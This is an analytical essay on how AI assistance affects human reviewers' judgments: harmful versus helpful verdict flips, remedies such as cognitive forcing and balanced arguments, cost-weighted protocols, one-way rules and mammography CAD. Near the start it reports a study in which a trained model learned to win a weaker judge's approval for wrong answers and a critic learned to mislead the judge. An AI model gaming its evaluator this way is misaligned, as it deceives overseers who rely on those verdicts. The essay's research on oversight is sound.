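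ASD doesn't replace a flip count, because it doesn't record which cases the judge would have got right alone. When two equally matched debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the AI under test takes, so ASD becomes a measure of the judge's accuracy. Harmful and helpful flips then cancel out, as they do in the net gain. ASD also relies on models that lie because a researcher told them to, and they may not lie as well as a model that has learned to.

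Training tests more directly what a protocol rewards. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-level maths, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less related to the truth. When the same model was also trained as a critic, rewarded for getting solutions rejected, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the answer key replaced the judge.

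In early runs without a word limit, the critic also learned to mislead the judge. Its critiques grew much longer, and it eventually won on almost all problems, which must have included many with correct solutions. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a real fault. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless the training includes some such restriction.

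## Can harmful flips be reduced without losing the corrections?

Anything that makes evaluators follow an aid less often will prevent harmful flips, but it will usually prevent some corrections too, as the one-line warning to AI judges did. A better remedy would help evaluators tell good advice from bad. In two experiments, people followed wrong advice much less often, with little loss when the advice was right. One experiment put an obstacle between people and the AI's suggestion, and the other replaced the suggestion with arguments for and against several options. It's less clear that people became better at judging advice, because they may just have relied more on their own knowledge.

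### A test for remedies

A rise in accuracy can mean that people have become more discerning, or only that they now follow the AI more often. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI is right on 70% of yes/no questions and a person follows a random half of its recommendations, so the person's accuracy is 50%. Two remedies raise that accuracy to 60% in opposite ways.

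| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Sum | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 50% | 50% | 100 | 50% |
| Remedy that makes the person more discerning | 43% | 100% | 143 | 60% |
| Remedy that makes the person more trusting | 86% | 0% | 86 | 60% |

A graph of the rows shows the difference, with the share of right advice followed on the horizontal axis and the share of wrong advice overridden on the vertical axis. A perfect evaluator is in the top right corner, and one who copies the AI is in the bottom right. Evaluators who can't tell right advice from wrong follow both equally often, so their two percentages add up to 100 and they fall on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. A remedy that makes them follow all advice more often, or all advice less often, moves them along that diagonal, while one that helps them tell right advice from wrong moves them towards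 the top right corner and raises the sum.

Accuracy can change even if the sum doesn't. When the AI is right on 75% of cases, following one more percent of the right advice raises accuracy three times as much as overriding one more percent of the wrong advice. People who start to follow all advice more often will therefore become more accurate but also make more harmful flips.

The sum also rises when knowledgeable people ignore the AI, which is a weakness. Someone who gets 80% of yes/no questions right without help will agree with 80% of right advice and reject 80% of wrong advice even if they read none of it. Their sum is 160, while someone who copies all the advice gets 100. Researchers who record first answers can avoid this problem by plotting only the disagreements, with RAIR (the share of corrections accepted) on the horizontal axis and RSR (the share of right answers kept) on the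 vertical axis. A person who switches at random then gets a sum of 100, however much they know. Without first answers, researchers can at least check whether people did better than someone who copied the AI on a random share of the questions and ignored it on the rest.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Doctors sometimes use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to make themselves think when making a decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried similar measures, called cognitive forcing, on people receiving AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in nine of every twelve meals.

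In the ordinary designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure. In the three forcing designs, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then decide whether to change. Some participants also worked without AI. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. (The column for meals the AI got right follows from the other two.)

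| | AI right | AI wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Immediate suggestion | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 67% | 27% | 57% |

On the meals the AI got wrong, immediate suggestions cut accuracy from 49% to 8%, so they must have overturned at least 84% of the correct choices people would have made alone. With cognitive forcing, suggestions overturned at least 45%. On the meals the AI got right, the accuracy gain over working alone was 32 points with immediate suggestions and 27 with forcing, a difference that could be due to chance. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) lists cognitive forcing among the remedies that reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, though any increase in under-reliance here was small.

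Forcing raised scores by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered them by five when it was right, so it did more than make people follow all advice a little less. But these results don't show that people scrutinised the suggestions. Someone who copied the AI on 45% of the meals and ignored it on the rest would have scored 67% when the AI was right and 27% when it was wrong, the same as people scored with forcing. With immediate suggestions, people did worse than this kind of mix of copying and ignoring the AI. Forcing may therefore have got people to use what they already knew, without making them any better at judging the AI.

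Overall accuracy barely changed, because the AI was right on most meals. If it had been wrong on only 10% of them and people had behaved the same way, forcing would have lowered accuracy by two or three points.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). People who liked or trusted a design more also tended to do worse when its AI was wrong, so a company that lets reviewers choose their favourite tool may end up with the more misleading one.

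Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people's success rate on the full task (choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement) rose from 2% to 11%. Other people's rate rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be chance. On the ingredient alone, though, both groups improved by similar amounts, 21 and 17 points.

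The three forcing designs did not differ detectably in their effects, so the experiment can't show whether clicking, waiting or answering first works best. In the re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, answering first did not make people better at choosing when to follow the AI.

### Arguments instead of a recommendation

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and explain why it is illegal. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of AI help with this task on 450 people in Germany. Each participant looked through 12 invented posts, two of them illegal, and had to match the illegal ones to the right provision of German law.

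One group of 150 saw a single recommended provision with a short reason. A second group saw arguments for and against several provisions but no recommendation, and a third had no AI. For both AI groups, the help was right on one illegal post and wrong on the other. When it was wrong, the arguments shown to the second group made the strongest case for the same wrong provision that was recommended to the first.

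| | Right provision when the AI was right | Right provision when the AI was wrong | Median time when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

Replacing the recommendation with arguments raised accuracy by 28 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 4.7 when the AI was right. The loss could be due to chance, but it could also be as large as 13 points, because with 150 people in each group the margin of error is about eight points either way. Sekwenz and colleagues tested whether the two groups' accuracy differed by less than five points when the AI was right, and could not establish that it did.

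At the measured rates, the arguments would give higher overall accuracy than recommendations if the AI was wrong on more than about 14% of posts. If the true loss were 13 points, the threshold would rise to nearly a third. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, which favours the arguments, so a platform with a very accurate AI might do better with recommendations.

The arguments helped most when the AI's error was plausible, such as confusing incitement to crime with hate speech. They helped less when the AI pointed to an irrelevant law, because people often rejected those recommendations anyway. This is encouraging for oversight because reviewers are likely to miss plausible errors.

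But this result, too, might come from people ignoring the AI. Suppose people working alone would match 80% of these posts to the right provision. Someone who ignored the arguments on nine posts in ten and copied the AI's favoured provision on the tenth would score 82% when the AI was right and 72% when it was wrong, almost the same as the group that saw arguments. In that case, arguments would still be safer than a recommendation, but the AI would contribute very little. The accuracy tests compare only the two AI groups, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

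Better classification also didn't lead to better reports in other respects. Participants who saw arguments wrote no better explanations. When the AI favoured an overly broad provision, 91.7% of those who saw arguments chose a severe measure such as removing the post, compared with 81.5% of those who saw a recommendation, though this difference could be due to chance.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested a similar display. They asked 290 people whether a given theme linked some of the 16 words in a puzzle, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation were not detectably more accurate than people who saw only a recommendation, though they spent 48.5 seconds on each puzzle rather than 28.9.

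Recommendations did make people readier to say the theme was present, whereas people who saw only the evidence were about as ready to say so as those without AI. Benk and Miller don't separate the puzzles the AI got right from those it got wrong, so a gain on one kind may have cancelled a loss on the other. Still, their study is a reason not to expect 28 points from every such display.

Telling people what to avoid, as a critique does, can also mislead them. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), some participants saw a list of treatments that the AI advised against. When the list wrongly included a good treatment, participants chose the listed treatments in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without AI. Other participants saw recommended treatments and followed poor recommendations about as readily as good ones.

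### Splitting the advice into parts

Another idea is to show people how an AI reached its verdict, so they can spot a weak step. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people, who judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. The AI was right on 75% of the listings. One group saw only its overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, each with an explanation. Of the other two groups, one got the separate verdicts and the other got an explanation.

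| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Sum | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 111.6 | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 112.8 | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose by five points. The rate at which people followed correct advice rose by 9.6 points, but the rate at which they overrode wrong advice fell by 8.4, so the sum of the two rose by only 1.2. This is almost exactly what would happen if people had just agreed with the AI more often. Copying the AI every time would have raised their accuracy further, to 75%.

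Showing the separate verdicts changed people's decisions when the verdicts agreed, but made almost no difference when they conflicted. On listings where they agreed, people who saw them followed right advice 80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%, and overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, down from 37.5%. People treated agreement as confirmation, although it was no evidence that the AI was right. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two verdicts matched.

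There were only eight wrong listings of each kind, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. But both verdicts came from the same model, and a reviewer who reads several matching critiques from one model could easily make the same mistake.

Explanations that show similar examples seem to have much the same effect. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples accepted more of the correct advice than people who saw an explanation based on features of the case. They also kept fewer of their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation.

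### Asking a second person

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding the AI's answer from the people who judge. A person and an AI each give a verdict separately. If they agree, that verdict stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues simulated this protocol on ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses, deepfake videos and hotel reviews, using answers people had already given without AI. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by an average of 4.45 points.

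The improvement comes mostly from siding with the AI more often, as the cases where the first person and the AI disagreed show.

| | AI's right answer adopted | AI's wrong answer rejected | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person sees the AI's advice | 34% | 80% | 114 |
| Second person breaks the tie | 71% | 47% | 118 |

The AI was right in a disagreement on 21% of all cases and wrong in one on 13%. In every hundred cases, advice therefore led to about seven corrections and three harmful flips, while the tiebreaker produced about 15 corrections and overturned seven correct judgments. Adopting the AI's answer in every disagreement would have made 21 corrections and overturned 13 correct judgments, for the same net gain of about eight. (These rounded averages put the tiebreaker's advantage over advice at 3.5 points, slightly less than the researchers' own estimate.)

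This protocol increases harmful flips, and it needs a second person on 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. But a skilled tiebreaker helps a great deal. When the first person was among the least accurate third and the tiebreaker among the most accurate third, the protocol beat AI advice by 17 points. With a tiebreaker from the least accurate third, it did slightly worse than AI advice.

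### Which remedies pass

The clearest success came from the search results and quotations in the fact-checking experiment, which helped raters when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Raters could not have achieved this by copying the AI on some sentences at random and ignoring it on the rest. But this is only one experiment, and the benefit didn't last as the raters improved.

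Cognitive forcing and balanced arguments pass the easier test, since both prevented far more errors on wrong advice than they caused on right advice. Separate verdicts fail it, although they raised accuracy. The evidence for forcing is somewhat broader than the evidence for balanced arguments. Raees and Papangelis list forcing among the few remedies that improved reliance, and report that several others had no effect or a negative one. The large benefit from balanced arguments comes from a single experiment in which each person saw one piece of wrong advice.

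When reviewers are often right on their own and their aid is unreliable, the obvious remedy to try is having them record an answer before they see the aid. This adds little effort if they must read the work anyway, and the recorded answers let the organisation count harmful and helpful flips in its own reviews.

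## How should unequal error costs decide the choice of protocol?

Accuracy gives the same weight to approving bad work as to rejecting good work. If merging a dangerous patch does far more harm than rejecting a sound one, an aid can raise accuracy and still leave an organisation worse off. The best protocol then depends on how many wrong rejections the organisation would accept to avoid one wrong approval, and on which verdicts the aid changes.

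### Putting a price on each error

The expected cost of a protocol is

cost = (wrong approvals × cost of each) + (wrong rejections × cost of each)

Let a wrong rejection cost 1 unit and a wrong approval cost *r* units. At a cost ratio *r* of 10, merging one bad patch does as much damage as rejecting ten good ones.

Suppose an evaluator reviews 1,000 outputs of an AI system, of which 100 are bad. Working alone, the evaluator rejects 70 of the bad outputs and approves 720 of the 900 good ones, for an accuracy of 79%. An aid then changes some verdicts in each direction.

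| | Bad outputs (100) | Good outputs (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without the aid | 30 approved | 180 rejected |
| Harmful flips | 18 | 10 |
| Helpful flips | 8 | 140 |
| Errors with the aid | 40 approved | 50 rejected |

Accuracy rises to 91%, and the evaluator abandons only 28 of 790 correct judgments, a harmful flip rate of 3.5%. But most of those flips are approvals of bad outputs, the errors that do the most damage. The evaluator abandons 18 of 70 correct rejections (26%) and 10 of 720 correct approvals (1.4%), so the number of bad outputs that get through rises from 30 to 40.

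If a wrong approval costs *r* times as much as a wrong rejection, the total cost, in units of one wrong rejection, is 30*r* + 180 without the aid and 40*r* + 50 with it. The aid adds 10 wrong approvals and removes 130 wrong rejections, so it is worse than no aid when *r* is greater than 13.

For any aid, let *h* and *g* be the numbers of harmful and helpful flips, with a subscript for bad or good outputs. The aid changes the cost by

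*r*(*h*<sub>bad</sub> − *g*<sub>bad</sub>) + (*h*<sub>good</sub> − *g*<sub>good</sub>)

and lowers it when this sum is negative. An aid that reduces both kinds of error is worth having at any ratio, and one that increases both never is. If the aid increases wrong approvals and reduces wrong rejections, as here, it lowers the cost only while *r* is below (*g*<sub>good</sub> − *h*<sub>good</sub>)/(*h*<sub>bad</sub> − *g*<sub>bad</sub>). If it does the opposite, it lowers the cost only while *r* is above that same fraction.

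The break-even ratio also depends on how much of the work is bad. If only 10 outputs in 1,000 were bad and the evaluator flipped at the same rates, the aid would add one wrong approval and remove 143 wrong rejections, for a break-even ratio of 143. If half the outputs were bad, the ratio would be about 1.4. Test sets often contain a far higher share of bad work than evaluators see in practice, so anyone who calculates a break-even ratio from a test set should first weight the flip rates by the shares of good and bad work that evaluators see in practice.

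Even with the right mix, the ratio can be very uncertain. To show this, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes testing, for each cost ratio, whether people with AI recommendations do better than people alone, and then whether they do worse. This separates the ratios where the AI's help is better from those where no help is better and those where the data are inconclusive. If the 1,000 outputs were a random sample and the flips were independent, one-sided tests at the 5% level would favour the aid below a ratio of about 7 and no aid above roughly 75. The range in between is wide because the rise in wrong approvals is estimated from only 26 flips, 18 one way and 8 the other. To narrow it, researchers would need to test more bad outputs, since extra good ones would hardly help.

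### A rule that works in one direction

Nearly all of the aid's benefit in the example, and most of its harm, comes from turning rejections into approvals. An organisation could forbid those changes by having the evaluator record a verdict before seeing the aid, then allowing only changes from approval to rejection. Under this one-way rule, the evaluator would still catch the 8 extra bad outputs and wrongly reject the 10 extra good ones, leaving 22 wrong approvals and 190 wrong rejections.

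| Protocol | Bad approved | Good rejected | Accuracy | Cost at *r* = 5 | Cost at *r* = 10 | Cost at *r* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 30 | 180 | 79.0% | 330 | 480 | 780 |
| Full aid | 40 | 50 | 91.0% | 250 | 450 | 850 |
| One-way rule | 22 | 190 | 78.8% | 300 | 410 | 630 |
| Reverse rule (may only turn rejections into approvals) | 48 | 40 | 91.2% | 280 | 520 | 1,000 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 900 | 10.0% | 900 | 900 | 900 |

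The one-way rule beats the full aid when 22*r* + 190 is less than 40*r* + 50, or when the ratio is above 140/18 (about 7.8). It beats working without the aid when the ratio is above 1.25. The full aid is worse than no aid above a ratio of 13, but the one-way rule is better than both in that range, so the organisation should not discard this aid at any ratio.

Accuracy is a poor guide here because the most accurate protocol in the table, the reverse rule, also lets through the most bad outputs of any protocol that involves a review. The one-way rule is slightly less accurate than no aid at all. Above a ratio of about 32, the organisation would do best to reject every output unread, which suggests that neither the outputs nor the reviewing is good enough for such high-stakes work.

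An organisation can use different rules for different kinds of work. A bug in an internal dashboard may do little more harm than a delayed fix, while a bug in login code may do hundreds of times more. A company could therefore let the aid overturn rejections of dashboard patches but not login patches.

It could also send withdrawn rejections to a second reviewer. With the full aid, the evaluator withdraws 158 rejections, 140 of good outputs and 18 of bad ones. If the second reviewer judged all 158 correctly, 22 bad outputs would get through, as under the one-way rule, but 50 good ones would be rejected instead of 190. The extra reviews would be worthwhile if each cost less than about 0.89 times as much as a wrong rejection (140/158). Real reviewers make mistakes, though, and one who reads the same critique may be misled by the same argument.

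All these figures depend on the evaluator's first verdicts staying the same under every rule. Evaluators may be more reluctant to reject if they know that a rejection is final, and may check less carefully the first time if they know that an aid will follow.

### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Few managers could say whether a wrong approval costs 8 or 13 times as much as a wrong rejection. It may be easier to say how likely a patch must be to contain a serious fault before they would hold it back. If the chance that an output is bad is *p*, approving it costs *p* × *r* on average and rejecting it costs 1 − *p*. Rejecting is cheaper when *p* is above

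*p*<sub>t</sub> = 1/(1 + *r*)

which is the threshold probability. A manager who would hold back any patch with at least a 10% chance of a serious fault has an implied cost ratio of 9. Medical researchers use the same conversion in the other direction. In *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, for example, a threshold of *p*<sub>t</sub> implies that one missed case is as bad as (1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>)/*p*<sub>t</sub> false alarms.

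The evaluator withdraws 158 rejections, and 18 of those outputs (11.4%) are bad. Withdrawing these rejections makes sense only if the organisation is willing to approve work with an 11.4% chance of being bad, and that threshold corresponds to the ratio of 7.8. The evaluator also withdraws 18 approvals, and 8 of those outputs (44%) are bad. A threshold of 44% corresponds to the ratio of 1.25.

Unequal costs also change how many harmful flips a rational evaluator would make. If the 158 disputed rejections all look alike, an evaluator with a 15% threshold should withdraw every one, making 18 harmful flips, while an evaluator with a 5% threshold should withdraw none, leaving 140 good outputs rejected. For a similar reason, Guo and colleagues measure reliance errors by the payoff they lose, since following the AI too often hardly matters when the person's answer would have been about as good.

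Vickers and Elkin built a method on this threshold in 2006, called decision curve analysis, for judging medical tests and prediction models. It calculates a net benefit, which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* defines as

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × *w*

In the review example, sensitivity is the share of bad outputs that the evaluator rejects, specificity is the share of good outputs that the evaluator approves, and prevalence is the share of outputs that are bad. The weight *w* is the odds at the threshold, *p*<sub>t</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>), which equals 1/*r*. When *r* is 10, the full aid has a net benefit of 0.60 × 0.10 − 0.056 × 0.90 × 0.1, or 0.055. The net benefit is 0.052 with no aid and 0.059 with the one-way rule. A net benefit of 0.059 is equivalent to rejecting 59 bad outputs in every 1,000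 outputs and no good ones.

Net benefit always ranks protocols in the same order as the cost formula, because it equals the prevalence minus the cost per output divided by *r*. It has the advantage of two built-in baselines, treating every patient and treating none, which here correspond to rejecting every output (a net benefit of 0.010 at a ratio of 10) and approving every output (a net benefit of zero). A protocol that scores below either baseline isn't worth the evaluator's time.

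In *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) emphasise that the method works directly on a data set, without the outside information on costs and preferences that a full decision analysis usually needs. People who disagree about the exact threshold can still agree on a protocol. In the example, the one-way rule is best at every threshold from 4% to 11%.

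In *Decision curve analysis*, the threshold sets the weight on false positives and also determines which patients the model classifies as positive, so the number of errors changes with the threshold. But a human evaluator who only says yes or no provides a single set of error counts. If the organisation told evaluators that a wrong approval is 20 times as bad as a wrong rejection, they would presumably reject more, and the organisation would have to count the errors again.

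### Aren't the final errors all that matter?

The cost formula includes only final errors, so one could object to counting flips at all. A total of 40 wrong approvals and 50 wrong rejections has the same expected cost however the errors arose. For the same error counts before and after the aid, the number of harmful flips could be anything from 10 to 90 without changing that cost.

The objection is correct as long as costs depend only on outcomes and the evaluators, the aid, the rule and the mix of work stay as they were in the test. An organisation that will use one of two tested protocols exactly as tested needs only the number of wrong approvals and wrong rejections under each. Counting flips is useful when one of those conditions may change.

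If the organisation considers changing to the one-way rule, the final errors alone narrow the outcome only to between zero and 30 wrong approvals and between 180 and 230 wrong rejections. With the flip counts, we can predict 22 and 190. The organisation should still test the rule before relying on it, since evaluators may behave differently under it. But there are many possible rules, and one experiment that records first answers shows which are worth testing.

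The aid may also get worse, or someone may tamper with it. If it endorsed 30 of the 70 bad outputs that the evaluator had caught, the 18 harmful flips give a yielding rate of 60%. If it endorsed 60, the rate is 30%. The final errors are the same in both cases. But if an attacker made the aid endorse every bad output and these rates held, the evaluator would approve 72 of the 100 bad outputs in the first case and 51 in the second.

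Flips also show when two checks have stopped being independent. Suppose the organisation releases an output only if the evaluator and the aid both approve it. Working alone, the evaluator misses 30 bad outputs. The aid flags 10 of these and endorses the other 20, so 20 get past both checks. If the evaluator sees the aid's verdict before deciding, the evaluator catches 8 of the 10 flagged outputs, but the aid would have blocked those anyway. The evaluator also approves 18 bad outputs that the aid endorses and that the evaluator would have rejected alone. The evaluator's misses rise from 30 to 40, while the number of bad outputs that get past both checks rises from 20 to 38.

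An organisation could find those 38 by testing the two checks together, without counting flips, so the objection holds in that case too. But if it measured each check separately and assumed they fail independently, it would badly underestimate the damage.

### Is causing an error worse than failing to prevent one?

Some researchers judge an error by what would have happened otherwise as well as by its outcome. In *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022) interpret the medical principle "do no harm" as implying that causing the death of a patient who would have survived untreated is worse than withholding a treatment that would have saved a life. In oversight, the equivalent view is that approving a bad output is worse if the evaluator would have caught it without the aid.

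If each error the aid causes counts double, the 40 wrong approvals, which include 18 harmful flips, count as 58, and the 50 wrong rejections, which include 10, count as 60. The full aid then becomes worse than no aid once a wrong approval is more than 4.3 times as bad as a wrong rejection, rather than 13 times.

On this view, flips are part of the cost, which makes the cost hard to measure. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that outcome data give only a range for a policy's expected value under such preferences, just as comparing separate groups gives only a range for harmful flips. In the example, if we knew only the final errors with and without the aid, the new break-even ratio could be anywhere from 1.6 to 6.5.

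*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) disputes this reading of the Hippocratic principle. Modern medical ethics often treats "first, do no harm" as the duty of nonmaleficence, which the paper argues may in practice mean giving each patient a due standard of care. A doctor who meets that standard may have done no wrong even if the patient would have done better with another treatment. By analogy, an organisation that uses a sound, well-tested protocol would not wrong anyone just because the aid led to a few errors that the evaluator would have avoided alone.

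Giving double weight to errors the aid causes can also increase the total damage. Suppose an aid talks the evaluator into approving 18 bad outputs but catches 25 others that the evaluator would have approved, with no effect on good outputs. Wrong approvals fall from 30 to 23. With the double weight, those 23 count as 41, which is more than the 30 without the aid, so the organisation would reject the aid and let through seven more bad outputs.

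The choice also depends on which protocol evaluators already use. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) calls harm "inherently relative" and requires the decision-maker to name a reference policy. If evaluators already use the full aid, the errors to count twice are those that removing it would cause, on the 8 bad outputs and 140 good ones that they judge correctly only with its help. Removing the aid would then be justified only above a ratio of 135, whereas the same preferences give a break-even ratio of 4.3 if the other protocol came first.

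That paper nevertheless proposes keeping individual harm below an acceptable level while maximising total benefit, and describes a policy that harms nobody as unrealistic. For an organisation reviewing code, costs based only on the outcome seem the better default, since a bad patch does the same damage to users whether or not the evaluator would have caught it alone. A limit on harmful flips is easier to defend when the flips affect an identifiable group, such as patients with a condition that doctors already diagnosed well.

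### The one-way rule in breast screening

Radiologists worked under a version of the one-way rule for years. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. A missed cancer corresponds to a wrong approval, and an unnecessary recall corresponds to a wrong rejection.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such system, ImageChecker, in June 1998. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record describes software that draws the radiologist's attention to areas of the image after the initial reading. That description sets the order of the two steps but leaves open what the radiologist should do about a suspicious area that the software doesn't mark.

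According to a November 2004 FDA summary, Kodak's directions for its mammography CAD software specify that a missing mark "does not warrant a reversal of a work-up decision" from the unaided reading. Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy, published a copy of the summary as *KODAK MAMMOGRAPHY CAD ENGINE*. iCAD's *SecondLook Digital for Agfa CR Labeling and User Manual* (2009), for use outside the United States, has the same rule. Once a radiologist has decided on a work-up, the marks "must not change the decision", though they may reveal further places to examine.

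*Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (Nover, Jagtap and colleagues, 2009) presents both steps as general FDA requirements for radiologists. The documents above support only the narrower claim that the FDA approved products whose directions contained these rules.

The ban on reversals makes sense even if a missing mark is informative. Kodak's software failed to mark 12.7% of cancers. Suppose it also leaves unmarked 60% of the harmless spots that worry radiologists, and that its errors are independent of theirs. A spot with a 20% chance of being cancer would then have about a 5% chance if the software didn't mark it. A radiologist who recalls patients at a 2% risk should still recall this one. But a spot that started at 5% would drop to about 1%, and the ban would require a recall even though the risk was below the radiologist's threshold. A blanket ban is simple to follow, but it leads to some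 needless recalls.

Kodak tested its software under the rule that radiologists could not change a positive reading to a negative one. Eight radiologists read 228 cases, first without the software's marks and then with them. The share of cancers they detected rose from 71% to 75%, and their false positive rate rose from 33% to 38%. The rule prevented either rate from falling, so the study measured what the software adds when radiologists obey the rule. It couldn't show how many correct findings they would have dropped without it.

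The same study simulated another one-way protocol, in which two radiologists read each case independently and either can order a recall. Detection rose to 85% and false positives to 50%. Each extra percentage point of detection came with about 1.2 extra points of false positives, almost the same ratio as with the software. If the extra detection justifies the software's extra recalls, it also justifies the second radiologist's, leaving aside the second radiologist's salary. However, the margins of error are wide, and the radiologists expected more cancers than they would see in ordinary screening.

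Cancer is much rarer in practice than in tests of these aids, so each extra cancer found comes with many more false alarms. Innolitics' *M-VU ALGORITHM ENGINE* contains the FDA's 2012 summary for another CAD product, which 21 radiologists tested on 140 cases with cancer and 140 without. Detection rose from 86.5% to 90.1%, while the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 64.9% to 62.3%. That is less than one extra false alarm for each extra cancer found in the test. If the same changes applied to a population in which five women in 1,000 had cancer, there would be roughly 140 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

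That projection may be too pessimistic, because radiologists recall far fewer healthy women in practice than in these tests. In a study by Freer and Ulissey, which Nover and colleagues describe, introducing CAD raised the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7% and increased the number of cancers found by 19.5%. Recalls and cancers rose by almost the same proportion, so the extra recalls were about as likely to find cancer as the others.

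A one-way rule can't increase the number of missed cancers if radiologists follow it and read as carefully as before. The FDA's 2002 summary for Second Look, in Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK*, makes a similar claim, that the potential for missed lesions does not increase when radiologists use the software as labelled. Its evidence shows why the first reading should be monitored too. Ten radiologists ordered work-ups for 657 of 3,946 women before they saw the software's marks and for 20 more afterwards, an increase of 0.5 percentage points. But their rate before seeing the marks was 16.6%, compared with 13.3% in earlier months. The summary treats this gap as ordinary variation, but the gap is more than six times the apparent effect of the marks, and the radiologists may have read differently because they knew that the software would follow or that researchers were watching. They became readier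 to order work-ups in this study, but in daily use they could just as well become less careful.

Some evidence suggests that the directions didn't fully protect radiologists' judgment. AuntMinnieEurope's *cars report cad prompts range of behaviors in readers* describes research by Alberdi in which readers were less likely to recall a patient when the software showed no prompts, whether or not the patient had cancer. This could have happened because readers dismissed their own findings or because they searched less. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, also describe an over-reliance effect, with more misses and more false alarms when CAD fails.

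By 2016, more than 92% of US facilities offering digital mammography used computer-aided detection (CAD), according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, although several studies had found that it didn't improve diagnostic accuracy. Fenton, whose research AuntMinnie's *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* covers, suggested that doctors in everyday practice may not use the software as its designers intended. If so, a rule is weaker when it is only written in a manual than when the reviewing software enforces it, for example by locking a recorded rejection until a second person has looked at it.

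The one-way rule is no longer universal in mammography. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which is nonbinding guidance, covers software that radiologists consult after their own reading and software they can consult at any time during it. It recommends that companies justify any special rule for changing the initial interpretation. MammoScreen 4, a newer AI product in the FDA records that Innolitics republishes, displays its marks and suspicion scores while the radiologist is still reading. This design may leave no record of the radiologist's unaided verdict, and nobody can enforce a one-way rule without that record.
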